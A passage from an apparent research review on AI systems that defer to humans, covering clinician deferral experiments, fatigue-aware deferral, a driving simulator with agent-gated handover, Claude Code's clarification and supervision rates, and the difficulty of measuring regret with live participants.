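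Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison is exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or case order may explain part of the main result. Jabbour and colleagues also found a selection problem in their survey after collecting the data. In an earlier experiment on a wildlife conservation task, Bondi and colleagues (2022) found that deferral reduced the harm from inaccurate AI, but their participants saw either all of the AI's output or none of it.

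In this experiment, clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments after a deferral, but a program that estimated μ from clinicians working alone would predict 31%. The program could correct the error by estimating μ only from decisions that followed a deferral, but hospitals have no such records before they introduce the program.

### Fatigue and workload

Neither experiment was long enough to provide much evidence about tiredness. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day instead of the usual 50. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites a study in which long workdays made radiologists less accurate, and a test-track experiment that used brain recordings to study fatigue and mental underload in partly automated driving.

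The fatigue-aware method includes the human's cumulative workload in the state. The human's accuracy first rises with practice and then falls with fatigue, so each deferral changes how well they will handle later ones. The agent therefore has to know or learn the fatigue curve, which may differ from person to person.

### Real people in a driving simulator

In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan trained a driving program that asks for help. In the driving simulator, paid college students took over with a keyboard, with random delays added to imitate remote control. In the tests with walking and hopping robots, trained neural networks took the human's place.

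A separate "gating" program decides when to hand control to the student, who then says whether the request was justified, drives for four steps, and says whether this stretch of driving was better than the previous one. The gating program learns from both answers. The driving program receives a reward of −1 for the action just before each handover and 0 for its other actions, so it learns to avoid situations that need a human.

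Students were involved in 40% of the 20,000 training steps, whereas two other methods required a person to watch every step. The trained program, driving alone on new roads, completed 40% of its journeys, compared with 17% and 19% for programs trained with those two methods. The results are averages of three runs.

The students also rated how much they had to concentrate, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.6 with the gating program and 4.5 or more with the two methods that required constant watching. Stress was also lower, at 2.0 compared with 3.5 and 4.3. However, someone who has stopped concentrating may take over badly, and the ratings don't measure whether this happened.

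Xue and colleagues also prove that the team's value during training is at least

max{ V^μ, V^m } − 2ε/(1 − γ)²

where V^m is the value of the driving program alone and ε is the largest error in the rewards that the gating program has learned. The proof assumes a fixed μ. With γ = 0.99, as in their experiments, the amount subtracted is 20,000ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 100, so the guarantee is empty once ε exceeds 0.005.

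### Coding agents that stop to ask

Developers have begun to measure how often agents stop to ask questions in everyday use. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of Claude Code, a program that writes and runs software for its users. According to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial summary, Claude Code asks for clarification on complex tasks more than twice as often as users interrupt it. Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a company blog post, instead reports that Claude Code asks twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones.

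According to Darwin's post, the agent's most common reasons for stopping are to offer a choice between approaches (35%), gather diagnostic information (21%) and clarify a vague request (13%). In many of these cases, the agent is missing something only the user can supply, such as what the user wants. The user usually answers a question and leaves the work to the agent, so stopping is more like asking a mentor than handing over control.

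Users also supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, as The Decoder reports. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki. They seem to step in when something looks wrong rather than check every action. Growing trust may not be the only reason for this change. The default settings require approval for each action, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted in The Greek Courier, notes that some users may be adjusting the product to their preferences.

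Frequent requests can also make people careless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. If this happens, another request makes later answers less reliable, and a constant penalty c does not account for that effect.

### Measuring regret with live people

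None of these studies with live people measures regret. They report accuracy, completed journeys, ratings or the number of questions the agent asked. A count of questions does not show whether the agent asked at the right moments. To calculate regret, researchers would also need the value of the best policy with deferral, and for that they would have to know how well the person does in each state, including states where the agent never defers.

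A simulator would make this possible, since its designers know the transition probabilities, but μ would still take a long time to measure. Estimating the probability of a single choice to within 5 percentage points takes up to about 400 observations. For the roughly 1,875 states in Balazadeh and colleagues' driving task, that comes to about 750,000 decisions, or more than 200 hours at one per second. Researchers could reduce this time by using far fewer states or by assuming that a driver behaves much the same way in similar states. They would also have to collect observations under several deferral policies, because drivers may behave differently depending on how often they are called.
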